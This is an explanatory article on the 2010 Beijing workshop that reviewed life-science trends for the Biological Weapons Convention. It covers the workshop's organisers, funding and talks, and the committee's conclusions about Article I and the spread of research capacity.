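# The 2010 Beijing workshop on scientific trends and the Biological Weapons Convention

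## What was the Beijing workshop, and why was it held?

The 2010 Beijing workshop was an international meeting about research relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It ran from 31 October to 3 November 2010 at the Institute of Biophysics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Almost 80 scientists and policy experts from 28 countries took part, according to the National Research Council's *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011). The council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, appointed the committee that planned the meeting.

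The countries bound by the treaty, its States Parties, were due to assess how it was working at their Seventh Review Conference in December 2011, and the organisers wanted to give them an account of the science, written by scientists, in time for it. The first day dealt with advances that someone might misuse to improve old weapons or build new ones, and the second with detection, vaccines and other defences. Between the talks, participants split into groups of about 20 to discuss which developments of the previous five years mattered most, what technical hurdles remained before any of them became a cause for concern, and how anyone could keep track of them (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Background information on scientific and technological developments*, 2010).

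### What the treaty bans

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first international agreement to ban an entire class of weapons, and it is only about four pages long. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and some countries attached reservations that reduced it to a promise not to use them first. Under the BWC, States Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. By early 2011 it had 164 States Parties, and 13 more countries had signed but not ratified it.

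Article I defines the treaty's scope by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden germs. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Diplomats call this a general purpose criterion. For instance, researchers may lawfully turn bacterial toxins into experimental cancer treatments, as some have done, but the treaty prohibits making the same toxins for weapons. It also prohibits stocks far larger than any peaceful use could explain.

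The phrase about origin means that the ban covers a toxin that a chemist synthesises, or an organism that nobody could have built in 1972, just as it covers a natural one. The drafters did not have to foresee gene synthesis to cover it. Successive Review Conferences have confirmed this reading in what UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, calls additional understandings.

This flexibility makes the treaty harder to apply, because the purpose of an experiment can't be determined from its materials alone. Ralf Trapp, an arms control consultant who sat on the Beijing committee, writes in a chapter of the textbook *Preventing Biological Threats* (Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2015) that governments often struggle to discuss activities that they consider legitimate at home but might find suspicious in another country. The wording of Article I keeps the treaty from going out of date,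 but anyone judging whether a project has a plausible peaceful explanation must still find out what new techniques make possible.

Four other articles matter here:

- Article III forbids States Parties to help anyone else acquire biological weapons.
- Article IV requires each of them to take the national measures needed to enforce the ban at home.
- Article VI lets them ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach.
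- Article X calls for carrying out the treaty in a way that encourages the peaceful use of biology.

New science affects all of these. A new method can change what a national law needs to regulate, or what an investigator can find at the site of an alleged attack. The organisers therefore asked about these effects as well as the old question of whether some discovery fell outside Article I.

### A treaty without inspectors

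The BWC has no system for checking whether its members obey it. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol to add one. NTI, a US security organisation, describes a draft with national declarations, randomly selected visits to check them, and investigations of alleged cheating. On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports the US arguments that inspections would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site and would put American companies' secrets and biodefence work at risk. No other country at the talks withheld its support, but most were unwilling to continue without the United States.

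At the Review Conference later that year, the United States went further and called for a formal end to the negotiating group. It proposed annual meetings instead, according to the Arms Control Association. The conference adjourned for a year, and in 2002 the States Parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts and a meeting of States Parties each year on a set topic. This series is now called the intersessional programme. Scientific organisations came to Geneva as speakers and guests for some of the topics, such as codes of conduct for scientists in 2005 and the oversight of research in 2008.

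The treaty still had very little institutional support. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a large implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a standing Scientific Advisory Board. The BWC had the Implementation Support Unit, a UN secretariat in Geneva with a staff of three. That figure comes from a talk Piers Millett of the unit gave in Beijing, summarised in *Trends in Science and Technology Relevant to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Bowman, Hughes and colleagues, 2011).

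The treaty requires its States Parties to keep up with science. Article XII called for a conference within five years of the treaty's entry into force, which was to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments" that were relevant. The text required only one such conference, but States Parties have kept holding them, roughly every five years. According to the National Research Council, the scientific part of these conferences has been thin. Some governments and the secretariat submit background papers, and the final document typically notes them without addressing what the new developments mean for the scope of Article I. The council had a stake in showing a gap that its own workshop could help to fill, but UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon saw a gap too. A month after the workshop, he told the States Parties that they had a pressing need for "a structured and regular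 means of monitoring developments".

### The meetings it copied

The Beijing workshop took its format from an earlier one on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Around 2000 the OPCW began to prepare for that convention's first Review Conference and wanted to hear from chemists beyond its own advisory board, so it turned to the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the world body for the field. This was the first time an independent scientific organisation had been invited to contribute directly to the review conference of an arms control treaty. IUPAC had little experience of disarmament and no staff to spare, so the US National Academy of Sciences acted as secretariat for IUPAC's workshop, held in Bergen, Norway, in 2002.

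Jo Husbands and Katherine Bowman, who both worked on the Beijing meeting, describe its method in a chapter of the textbook by Whitby and colleagues. Researchers gave the kind of technical talk they would give anywhere, then discussed the implications for the treaty with government experts and arms control specialists. This made recruiting easier, since a chemist could take part without knowing any diplomacy. Participants also discussed the remaining obstacles to each technology, which helped temper some of the excitement about new results.

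Biologists who wanted to do the same for the BWC had no obvious organization to lead the effort, because the life sciences have perhaps a dozen international unions, while chemistry has one predominant one. IAP, the global network of science academies, took the lead and joined with the International Council for Science and Britain's Royal Society to hold a workshop in London in September 2006. Roderick Flower, a pharmacologist at Queen Mary University of London, chaired it. The participants concluded that the technologies relevant to the two treaties were converging, and that people needed to think about a wider range of threats than germs.

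IUPAC and the OPCW then organised a second chemical meeting in Zagreb, Croatia, in April 2007. *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Balali-Mood, Steyn and colleagues, 2008) describes the meeting. The organisers had learned from the Bergen meeting to start early, so they held this one a full year before the review conference it served. The London meeting had taken place only about three months before its conference, while the Beijing organisers allowed thirteen months.

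| Meeting | Treaty | Conveners | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen, 2002 | Chemical Weapons Convention | IUPAC, at the OPCW's request | 79 people from 34 countries |
| London, 2006 | BWC | Royal Society, IAP, International Council for Science | 84 people from 23 countries |
| Zagreb, 2007 | Chemical Weapons Convention | IUPAC and the OPCW, with the Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts | 68 people from 30 countries |
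| Beijing, 2010 | BWC | IAP, the international biochemistry and microbiology unions, Chinese Academy of Sciences, US National Research Council | Almost 80 people from 28 countries |

Some of the same people were also involved in Beijing. Flower chaired the committee, and Trapp, a co-author of the Zagreb report, sat on it. In a preface to the committee's report for the National Research Council, Flower writes that the organisers had learned from London that asking researchers to describe the state of their field worked, that government experts were extremely valuable, and that small groups needed enough time to go into detail.

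### Who did what in Beijing

The National Research Council appointed the organising committee, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences provided the venue. They convened the meeting with IAP, the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (IUBMB) and the International Union of Microbiological Societies (IUMS). Both unions are federations of national scientific societies and had taken an interest in codes of ethics for their members.

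IAP, founded in 1993 as the InterAcademy Panel, helps national academies advise governments and the public. It worked on the BWC through a Biosecurity Working Group, which its General Assembly agreed to create in 2003 and its executive council set up in 2004, so sources give both years. The founding members were the academies of China, Cuba, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Husbands and Bowman say the timing of the group's creation had much to do with the BWC's 2005 meeting on codes of conduct. Until then, it was mostly governments that had urged scientists to worry about biosecurity, and IAP hoped that scientists would listen more readily to other scientists. More than 60 academies endorsed the group's first product, the IAP (2005) *Statement on Biosecurity*, which sets out principles for anyone writing a code of conduct.

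The Dutch academy chaired the group until 2009. The Polish Academy of Sciences took over in early 2010, some months before the Beijing workshop, and its vice president, Andrzej Górski, became chair. By 2011 the academies of Australia, Egypt and India had joined. After Poland gave up the chair in 2014, the group worked ad hoc, according to the Royal Irish Academy's *Call for Experts* (2020), until IAP re-established it in 2020.

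Flower's committee had ten members, who worked in Brazil, China, France, Poland, South Africa, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members with ties to the conveners included Górski; Li Huang, who directed an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Iqbal Parker, who spoke for the biochemistry union at the opening reception.

In a written statement of task, the council told the committee to plan a workshop on trends that might matter for new or deadlier weapons, or for detecting, preventing and treating the effects of an attack. The committee was then to write a report with findings that all its members could agree on, and to explore what those findings might imply for the treaty. It was not to recommend any action in response, because the organisers held that policy choices belonged to the States Parties, whose governments have to weigh many things besides the state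 of the science. The rule probably also made it easier for academies from countries with very different views on verification to endorse the same project, though the organisers did not give that as a reason.

The statement of task suggested fields including immunology, neuroscience, synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and genomes) and aerosol delivery, but left the final choice to the committee. Members drew on their own knowledge, asked other scientists, and consulted experts in the governments and international organisations responsible for the treaty. They also returned to some subjects from the earlier workshops to see what had changed. As the organisers acknowledged, the topics were a sample of the life sciences, and other experts could have chosen different ones.

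The workshop's timing helped attendance, because the Chinese and Canadian governments were holding their own conference on the upcoming Review Conference at about the same time. A number of government experts attended the workshop and then stayed for that conference.

### Who paid, and what "independent" meant

The organisers described the workshop as independent input from the scientific community. Half of its eight funders were government bodies:

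- the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency
- the US Department of State
- the US National Institutes of Health
- the UK Global Partnership Programme

The other four were the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American charity, and three of the conveners: IAP, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the US National Academies.

The government funders also took part in the workshop. The agenda that Bowman and colleagues reprint lists welcome remarks from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the State Department and the British programme, and an evening session that the National Institutes of Health helped to organise. Lorna Miller of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory spoke for the British programme and later reviewed the draft summary of the talks. Seven of the participants came from the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

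This was not new. The National Research Council says that private foundations and the US academy paid for the Bergen meeting, but IUPAC's *Report to OPCW* also lists NATO, Norway's foreign ministry and a chemical industry council as backers. The OPCW paid a substantial share of the costs of the Zagreb meeting, which was held to advise it.

So "independent" meant that the committee controlled the findings and answered for them, not that the work was free of government money or participation. Both publications carry a notice that their views are not necessarily those of the funders, and outside reviewers read both drafts under the National Academies' usual procedures. The reviewers' comments are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much they changed the text. A sponsor probably had little to gain from pressuring a committee that could not make recommendations. Influence over the choice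 of topics is harder to rule out, since government experts had a say in it.

### Two publications

The rapporteurs' summary came first, in time for the April 2011 meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. Its authors were Katherine Bowman, Kathryn Hughes, Jo Husbands and Benjamin Rusek, who were all on the National Research Council's staff, and James Revill of the University of Sussex. It is a factual account of the plenary talks, and each speaker could correct the passage about their talk. It leaves out the small-group discussions and offers no findings. Bowman and colleagues state that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the committee or the council.

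The committee report, *Life Sciences and Related Fields*, followed in October 2011. It presents the consensus of Flower and the nine other members on three broad trends in the life sciences and what those trends could mean for the treaty. The committee drew on the talks, the small-group discussions, its own expertise and further sources. Flower credits Bowman, Husbands and Hughes with much of the early drafting of the report too. Each statement in the summary is what one speaker told the audience in Beijing, and the committee stands behind it only if it appears again in the report.

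## What did the speakers report about the science of 2010?

Eighteen people gave 20 talks and commentaries in the scientific sessions. The talks on Monday, 1 November, covered possible misuse, from the design and production of biological material to its delivery. Tuesday's talks covered protection and ended with a session on how scientists communicate. According to Bowman and colleagues, only a few speakers discussed what their work might mean for the treaty. Etienne de Villiers, who opened the first scientific session, said he had never considered that anyone might use his research to develop weapons.

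Participants discussed the implications in small groups, which met each afternoon and reported back the next morning. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reprinted the groups' discussion questions. Monday's session was titled "Possibilities for Malign Application". Its questions covered recent advances, technical hurdles and ways to keep track of developments. They also covered which developments were likely in the next five years, whether any might affect the concepts, materials or delivery mechanisms of biological weapons, and how to determine this.

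Tuesday's groups answered a similar list of questions about protection, covering whether new defences could deal with the threats discussed the day before and what gaps remained.

### Cheap sequencing and borrowed computers

De Villiers worked in bioinformatics, the use of computing and statistics to analyze biological data, at the International Livestock Research Institute in Kenya. He spoke about enabling technologies, which are general tools that speed up research in many fields. The most dramatic example was DNA sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical bases in DNA. The Human Genome Project had cost several billion dollars, although that sum paid for much more than sequencing. De Villiers said a laboratory could by then read a genome in a week for thousands of dollars.

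Part of the saving came from the Human Genome Project itself. The newer machines read DNA in short fragments, which software must then put in order, and this is much easier with a finished human genome to compare them with. The National Research Council found that since 2008 costs had fallen even faster than Moore's Law would predict. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

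Nobody agreed on what a genome cost, however. Andrew Pitt, a biologist at the University of Glasgow who spoke on both days, put it at about $5,000. Other figures from the time range from less than that to nearly four times as much:

| Cost of one human genome | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $4,400 | Complete Genomics, a sequencing company, 2010 | Chemicals and other consumables |
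| About $5,000 | Pitt, November 2010 | Not specified |
| Under $10,000 | National Research Council, 2011 | A laboratory's production costs, including labour and a share of the machines |
| About $10,000 | Complete Genomics, early 2011 | Reported price to the customer |
| $9,500 | Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, March 2011 | Price where there was a medical reason |
| $19,500 | Illumina, March 2011 | Standard price |

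These figures differ mainly because they count different things. Consumables are only part of what a laboratory spends. Production costs also include wages, equipment and the first round of data processing, but the council's figure excludes the cost of interpreting the result. The price a customer pays must also cover the company's other expenses, and a company may charge some customers less than others. Pitt's round number is close to the consumables figure, so he may have counted only consumables too.

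Greater accuracy also raises the price. The council put the cost of sequencing at about ten cents per million bases. A human genome has roughly three billion bases, so reading each one once would cost about $300. But laboratories read the same stretch many times to catch errors, and 30 readings would cost about $9,000.

Cheap sequencing created a new problem of how to analyse the data. Pitt said that laboratories worldwide had sequenced about 6,500 genomes but did not yet have the tools to analyse them fully. De Villiers described two ways for scientists without a supercomputer to get more computing power. In cloud computing, researchers rent time on powerful machines over the internet and pay only for what they need. In volunteer computing, members of the public let a project use their idle computers.

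His example of the second was Folding@home, a Stanford University project that studies how proteins fold and how misfolding causes disease. He said that 40,000 processors supported it in 2009, making it in effect the largest computer in the world. The project's website gave a figure of more than five million, but that counted every processor that had taken part since October 2000. The council noted that volunteers on such networks control how much capacity they give but don't know specifically how it is used. Such networks make ownership of a supercomputer a poor guide to who can do large-scale biological computing.

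De Villiers wanted to use these tools to track disease. In metagenomics, researchers sequence all the DNA in an environmental sample without first growing the organisms in a laboratory. He thought this could help researchers find where diseases persist between outbreaks and eventually develop vaccines and drugs.

### One pathway, 322 components

Pitt's first talk was about systems biology, which tries to turn biological knowledge into mathematical models that can predict how a cell or organism will behave. Biologists cannot tell what a cell will do just by reading its genome. To show how far the field still had to go, Pitt used the example of the epidermal growth factor receptor pathway, a chain of chemical signals through which cells respond to a growth-promoting protein. A team in Japan had mapped it in 2005 and found 322 components taking part in 211 reactions.

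A simple model of such a pathway needs one equation for each component. Suppose that A and B combine to form C. The speed of that reaction depends on how much A and B there is, and on a number k, the rate constant, which describes how readily they combine:

speed of the reaction = k × A × B

The amount of C then changes according to everything that makes it and everything that uses it up:

change in C = reactions that produce C − reactions that consume C

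Pitt's pathway requires 322 equations of this second kind, and they must be solved together because the product of one reaction is often an ingredient of another. Even if each reaction needs only one rate constant, researchers have to find 211 rate constants and the starting amounts of all 322 components, or 533 numbers in total. Many of these are hard to measure inside a living cell, and an error in one can spread to the rest.

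Pitt named the large number of parameters as one of the main limits on the field. That number was for one pathway, and for a complete system he expected about 4,000 calculations for genes and 5,000 for RNA (the molecule that carries instructions from genes), along with 50,000 interactions between proteins. Faster computers would help with the arithmetic, but someone would still have to collect the data, which was slow and expensive. Another difficulty was that some of the interactions are partly random, so the same conditions do not always lead to the same result.

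Drug designers and weapon designers would both face this problem. In the discussion afterwards, many participants said that scientists still had limited ability to predict the effects of a genetic change. They saw that this also made risk assessment difficult, because regulators can't easily judge the danger of an experiment whose result is unknown.

### Writing a genome

Pawan Dhar of the University of Kerala in India spoke about synthetic biology. He argued that biologists needed standards and rules of composition so that they could assemble new systems from known components, as engineers do. The best-known attempt at this was the BioBrick, a standardised piece of DNA with a defined function that researchers can combine with others. A designer who can trust each part does not have to work out the whole system from scratch.

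Dhar's group took six stretches of DNA with no history of being active from a common laboratory bacterium and made the cell produce proteins from them. Most had little or no effect on growth. One killed the cell for reasons the researchers could not explain, and growth returned to normal when they switched it off.

A few months before the workshop, a group led by the American biologist Craig Venter had reported a major result in the field. The group had chemically synthesised the complete genome of a bacterium, closely copied from a natural one, and put it into a cell of a related species after removing that cell's own DNA. With the new genome in control, the cell grew and reproduced. The group had not built an organism from scratch, however. The National Research Council pointed out that the cell's membrane and machinery were natural, and that making those from basic chemicals was still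 out of reach.

Dhar thought the method was prohibitively expensive and slow, and unlikely to scale up in the form Venter's group had used, but he expected cheaper ways of doing similar things. He forecast faster and less costly DNA synthesis, synthetic chromosomes, and simplified cells designed for particular uses. He also expected several large projects that did not rely on BioBricks, and more master's and doctoral programmes around the world. He gave no dates, so these forecasts indicate the field's general direction but are hard to check. He said the idea of someone firing microbes as bullets made him nervous, because these bullets think. He also said that scientists had so little experience of building organisms that it was hard to foresee the harm they might do, and that absolute control over the field was not possible.

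On the second day, Terence Taylor of the International Council for the Life Sciences quantified the trend, drawing on Robert Carlson's work charting the falling cost of biological technologies. In 2002, scientists had taken two years to synthesise a virus. More recently, Taylor said, others had synthesised viruses of comparable complexity in two weeks, and the cost of synthesis was falling at a similar rate. That is about a fiftyfold reduction in time in less than a decade. However, the comparison probably overstates how much of the gain came from better DNA synthesis alone, because it starts with a pioneering experiment, and scientists usually get faster once somebody has shown that something is possible.

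Taylor called advances in science the best defence and did not present these figures as a reason to hold research back. He warned against giving the impression that science was dangerous. He preferred to see biological risk as a spectrum, from natural disease to deliberate misuse, and recommended measures for all of it, such as ethics codes, staff screening and laboratory security.

The other Monday talks covered production, neuroscience and delivery. Ryszard Słomski and Julian Ma described how animals and plants can produce medicines, and James Eberwine discussed how much individual brain cells differ. Chad Roy and Jackie Ying spoke about inhaled vaccines and materials that carry drugs to particular parts of the body. In a commentary on the delivery talks, Kathryn Nixdorff of Darmstadt University of Technology said misuse of these advances was mainly a concern with state programmes, because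 it would take expertise, money and well-equipped laboratories.

### Tracing an attack to its source

Randall Murch of Virginia Tech, who had worked as a criminal investigator and a forensic scientist, explained how science could help governments identify who had used a biological weapon. He defined attribution as matching a sample of unknown origin to a known source with a high degree of scientific certainty. Investigators therefore need something to compare the evidence with, just as a fingerprint from a crime scene is of little use without a suspect's prints. They also need a method that other scientists have tested and accept.

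Murch said nobody had developed or validated such a method for most pathogens. Anthrax was the main exception, because of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which Nancy Connell of the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey reviewed. She said that in September and October of that year someone mailed seven letters to media and Senate offices in New York, Florida and Washington, contaminating 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died. Doctors gave preventive drugs to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed.

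The FBI's investigation drew on 29 laboratories and 5,730 environmental samples from 60 sites. Scientists first identified the strain of anthrax, then looked for rare mutations in the mailed spores. They searched for the same mutations in reference samples from 15 American laboratories and three overseas. A match could narrow the list of possible sources but could not by itself identify the sender. Connell did not say how sound the science was, because a National Research Council committee was still reviewing it.

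Investigators may not be able to repeat this elsewhere. Murch told the workshop that many of the tools were unique to the anthrax case, according to the National Research Council. The FBI also had reference samples, mostly from U.S. laboratories. An international inquiry might need samples from several governments, possibly including the one under suspicion.

Murch proposed a cooperative network to prepare for this. It would have an international collection of reference samples, agreed rules for collecting and sharing evidence, and at least one accredited laboratory authorised by the UN. He also listed basic scientific questions that a network could not settle by agreement. For example, researchers still needed better ways to tell a natural outbreak from an accidental or deliberate one, and to state how certain they were of a match.

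### Sensors, clinics and blood tests

Biosensors can help people notice an outbreak by detecting biological material and turning the result into a readable signal. In 2010, most of them were in central laboratories. Gary Resnick of Los Alamos National Laboratory expected portable ones, and said that two inventions would transform the field: a good handheld sensor and a cheap dipstick that almost anyone could use.

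Resnick cautioned that even these sensors had limits. No single device could suit everyone, because a sensor for biodefence has to be portable and process many samples, while one for diagnosing patients has other priorities. Designers can build sensors to detect a broad range of known threats, but these will not detect everything, and he told the audience to expect surprises. He regarded sensors as one part of a larger system for collecting information and responding to it.

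False alarms are another reason for that view. A network that ran 1,000 tests a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false positive, would raise about one false alarm a day. Officials would need other evidence to decide which alarms deserved a response. Participants also mentioned the cost of testing widely and the difficulty of picking out a new organism among the harmless microbes already in the environment.

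Raymond Lin of Singapore's National Public Health Laboratory gave a good example of how hard it is to measure even a well-studied outbreak. Singapore had used three methods to follow the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and Lin compared their estimates of how many people in the community had caught the virus by the end of September that year:

- Clinical surveillance, with laboratory tests on samples from doctors and hospitals, gave 5%.
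- Blood tests for antibodies gave 13%.
- A mathematical model based on symptoms reported by selected clinics, without laboratory tests, also gave 13%.

The most likely reason for the gap is that many infected people never gave a sample at the right time. Some have mild symptoms or none and do not see a doctor, while others go after the virus has become hard to find. Antibodies last much longer than the virus, so a blood test can reveal an infection that the patient never noticed. *Risk Factors for Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Seroconversion among Adults, Singapore, 2009* describes such testing in 828 adults. Researchers took blood before the outbreak and twice more during the follow-up, and counted people as infected if their antibodies to the virus had risen about fourfold or more.

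If 13% was right, clinical surveillance missed about eight of every 13 infections. But it produced results in close to real time, while antibody surveys are hard to organise and can only detect past infections. The model was easy to run and agreed with the blood tests, but agreement in one outbreak is weak evidence that it would work in the next. Lin said that models need to be checked against other methods. He was also unsure about using Google searches or Twitter to follow disease, because a news story can cause a spike in searches without any change in the number of sick people.

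Lin argued that preparing for natural outbreaks also prepares a country for an attack, since doctors and laboratories have to do much the same work in either case. National figures can miss a small cluster, so he stressed the role of the doctors who see the first patients. One participant, quoted by the National Research Council, said that surveillance without response was "nothing but the quantification of misery". Michael Jeger of Imperial College London warned that new plant health rules can take months or years to write, which may be too slow for a fast-moving crop disease.

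### Kenya, India and Indonesia

Several speakers came from countries that people in the field had not usually considered centres of advanced biology. They described their own projects, so they were presenting successes they had chosen. The projects involved trained scientists at established institutions. They are good evidence that research capacity was spreading between countries, but provide little evidence about amateurs.

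De Villiers and his colleagues in Kenya were building a biobank, a managed collection of biological samples, which he hoped other researchers would use. Their project on Rift Valley fever, a disease of livestock that also infects people, would produce large amounts of data. They planned to process it with distributed computing over new undersea cables along the East African coast. Two of the cables had opened in 2009 and a third in 2010, making computers on other continents far more useful to the team.

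In India, Dhar's centre had organised Biodesign India, the country's first synthetic biology event, to find out who was already working in the field and to discuss its ethics. The centre also set up a wiki, a website that its users can edit, where Indian laboratories could share information. This cost much less than building new laboratories.

Herawati Sudoyo of the Eijkman Institute for Molecular Biology explained why Indonesia wanted the same tools. The country had 15 million malaria cases and 42,000 malaria deaths in 2005, and more than half a million tuberculosis cases in 2007. Indonesian hospitals and research institutes had joined a clinical network with others in Thailand and Vietnam, and received training and technology from the University of Oxford and its partners.

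Sudoyo's other example, the Pan-Asian SNP Initiative, relied less on Western institutions. It catalogued genetic differences among Asian populations and brought together 93 researchers from 40 institutions in 11 countries. Asian scientists conceived, funded and carried out the project, with Japan, Singapore, China and Korea training colleagues from less wealthy countries. The researchers used the internet to work together at minimal cost.

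James Meadway of the Royal Society doubted that the internet had changed how scientists work as much as some people thought. Internet use had grown by 1,800% in China and 3,000% in Tunisia since 2000, but his figures, cited by the National Research Council, showed that only 10% of British researchers used Twitter in 2009 and 4% regularly wrote a blog. Most scientists were using the new tools to do familiar things faster. In the discussion, several participants said that the internet let people acquire knowledge they otherwise could not. After the delivery talks the day before, though, participants had pointed to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing the work, as a barrier to misuse.

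## What did the committee conclude, and how have its judgements held up?

Roderick Flower and the nine other committee members had to turn a varied set of talks into findings they could all accept. They organised their report around three trends: rapid advances in the life sciences, the spread of research capacity to more countries and to people outside traditional institutions, and the convergence of biology with other disciplines. The National Research Council published nine findings and four conclusions, and acknowledged that many of the findings would not surprise people who followed the field.

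| Subject | Findings | What the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| State of the science | I, II | No discovery since 2006 had fundamentally altered life sciences research, but general tools, especially those that rely on computing, had improved very quickly |
| Convergence | III | Biology was merging with other disciplines, which mattered to both the biological and the chemical treaty |
| Production | IV | Researchers could make proteins faster, with consequences for what national laws need to cover |
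| Defence | V, VI, VII | Forensics and portable sensors had advanced, and worked best alongside vaccines and disease surveillance |
| Participation | VIII | More States Parties could help to carry out the treaty |
| Obstacles | IX | Some fields would speed up once a technical roadblock fell, and scientists could help to spot when that happened |

### Still inside Article I

The committee's most important conclusion was that none of the trends it surveyed fell outside Article I. States Parties had faced this question from the start, because the treaty entered into force just as scientists were learning to combine DNA from different organisms, and some people feared that the technique would produce more dangerous ones. According to the National Research Council, the First Review Conference agreed that Article I covered the technique, and later conferences reaffirmed this for newer fields such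 as genome studies. The 2006 London workshop had also found nothing outside the ban.

The committee's conclusion has held up because Article I depends on purpose rather than technique. It's hard to think of a discovery that would have changed that conclusion, which also applies to a toxin designed with AI in 2026. But agreement on the treaty's wording does not settle disputes about particular projects. For instance, researchers who study how microbes cause disease sometimes make them more harmful in the process, and the National Research Council thought some States Parties might question whether such work violated Article I.

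The committee's second conclusion was that the developments would affect every major article of the treaty. Some effects would be helpful, such as better forensic tools for investigating an alleged attack. Others would make more work for governments. If States Parties clarified how Article I applied to a new field, for example, they might also have to change their national laws under Article IV.

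### Nothing fundamental since 2006

In Finding I, the committee set a strict standard for what counts as a fundamental discovery. Even the synthetic bacterial genome of 2010, which the committee called a milestone, did not meet it.

In June 2012, eight months after the committee's report came out, a group led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that scientists could program part of a bacterial defence system, CRISPR, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Earlier gene-editing methods generally required a new engineered protein for each target, whereas CRISPR required only a new piece of RNA, which is much easier to make. Laboratories around the world soon adopted it, and Charpentier and Doudna won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020.

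This doesn't make Finding I wrong, because the committee was reviewing the years since 2006. But scientists at the food company Danisco had already laid part of the groundwork in 2007, when they showed that bacteria used to make yoghurt could use CRISPR to resist viruses. Few people then would have recognised this as the beginning of a new way to edit genes.

The committee's warning to expect surprises has held up better. The committee declined to forecast the state of the life sciences, and the National Research Council illustrated why with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that plant researchers came across while trying to make petunias a deeper purple. CRISPR had a similarly unlikely origin. Its timing was also awkward for the treaty, because the next Review Conference was more than four years away.

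In its third conclusion, the committee expected all three trends to continue for the foreseeable future but thought it more useful to study what was driving or slowing each field. Commercial demand drove some fields, while those without a large market, such as vaccines for rare diseases, depended on governments and charities. By one estimate, the United States had spent $19 billion on biodefence research. But funding alone did not reliably predict progress, as large investments in systems and synthetic biology had by then produced few commercial products.

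### Designing life on a computer

The committee listed six roadblocks that scientists could watch:

- mathematical models that accurately predict how a biological system will behave
- enough knowledge of the immune system to adjust it in a controlled way
- more complex synthetic biological pathways
- delivery of medicines to chosen cells
- better understanding of the nervous system and how to treat it
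- small, affordable sensors that work in real time outside the laboratory

Biology's complexity was the main obstacle to design. The National Research Council argued that researchers struggled to model even a single signalling pathway, citing Andrew Pitt's example of one with 322 components. They therefore could not yet rationally design whole biological systems or make an organism from basic chemicals. The committee did not say how long either would take, but it expected complexity to remain a defining feature of biology.

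AI researchers have since found a way around part of this problem. An AI model can learn patterns from a large collection of known proteins or genomes and then propose new ones, without anyone writing equations like Pitt's. Cheap sequencing helped supply the training data.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures. Researchers have since moved from proteins to whole genomes. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange said that AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria had worked in the laboratory, and better than the best natural ones known. He also called this a very narrow part of biology.

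The committee was right that cells are hard to model, but this has limited design less than the committee implied. Viruses are comparatively easy to design because they have small genomes and rely on the cells they infect to reproduce. Designing a free-living organism is a much larger task, and making one from basic chemicals, which is what the committee described as out of reach, is a different task again.

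### More countries, and more people

The committee used "diffusion" to mean two things, one of which was the growth of research in more countries. The combined American and European Union share of the world's scientific articles fell from 69% in 1995 to 59% in 2008, while Asia's rose from 14% to 23%, according to figures cited by the National Research Council. Developing countries were also working with one another. For example, Cuban and Brazilian institutes jointly produced a meningitis vaccine and distributed about 19 million doses in four African countries between 2007 and 2009.

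Large gaps remained. About 6% of people in low-income countries had access to the web in 2007, and many African universities had frequent power cuts. Most direct suppliers of laboratory products were in Europe, North America and parts of Asia.

The other kind of diffusion was to people working outside universities, companies and government laboratories. Suppliers sold kits with the materials and instructions for common procedures, and other firms did work such as DNA sequencing for a fee. Some trained scientists used these services and second-hand equipment to set up their own laboratories.

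Students were also taking part, through the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. It gives teams standard DNA parts for designing a biological system. In 2010 it had 130 teams from more than 29 countries, though only five were from Latin America and Africa. Amateur biologists had also formed local groups, and some had opened shared laboratories in New York and California. The committee couldn't tell how widespread amateur biology was, but expected it to grow.

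The iGEM and amateur biology communities had both started to think about safety. iGEM required teams to answer questions about the risks of their projects, and Piers Millett of the treaty's Implementation Support Unit served as a judge. The FBI began meeting amateur biologists in 2009. The committee was less sure how to reach people who did not know about government rules or did not care about them.

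Kits and online teaching remove barriers for students and vaccine researchers, but as the National Research Council put it, "these same barriers also serve as impediments to misuse". The committee described this problem but did not solve it. The treaty has a similar tension between Article III, which forbids helping anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes.

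States Parties had argued about that balance since 1975. The dispute sharpened in the early 1990s, when the Australia Group, an informal forum of countries that coordinate their export controls, extended its work from chemical to biological weapons. The committee saw little hope of reversing diffusion and many reasons to welcome it. It stressed that it was important to monitor the trend and strengthen national controls, and pointed out that countries with new laboratories could contribute more to disease surveillance.

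### Where biology meets chemistry

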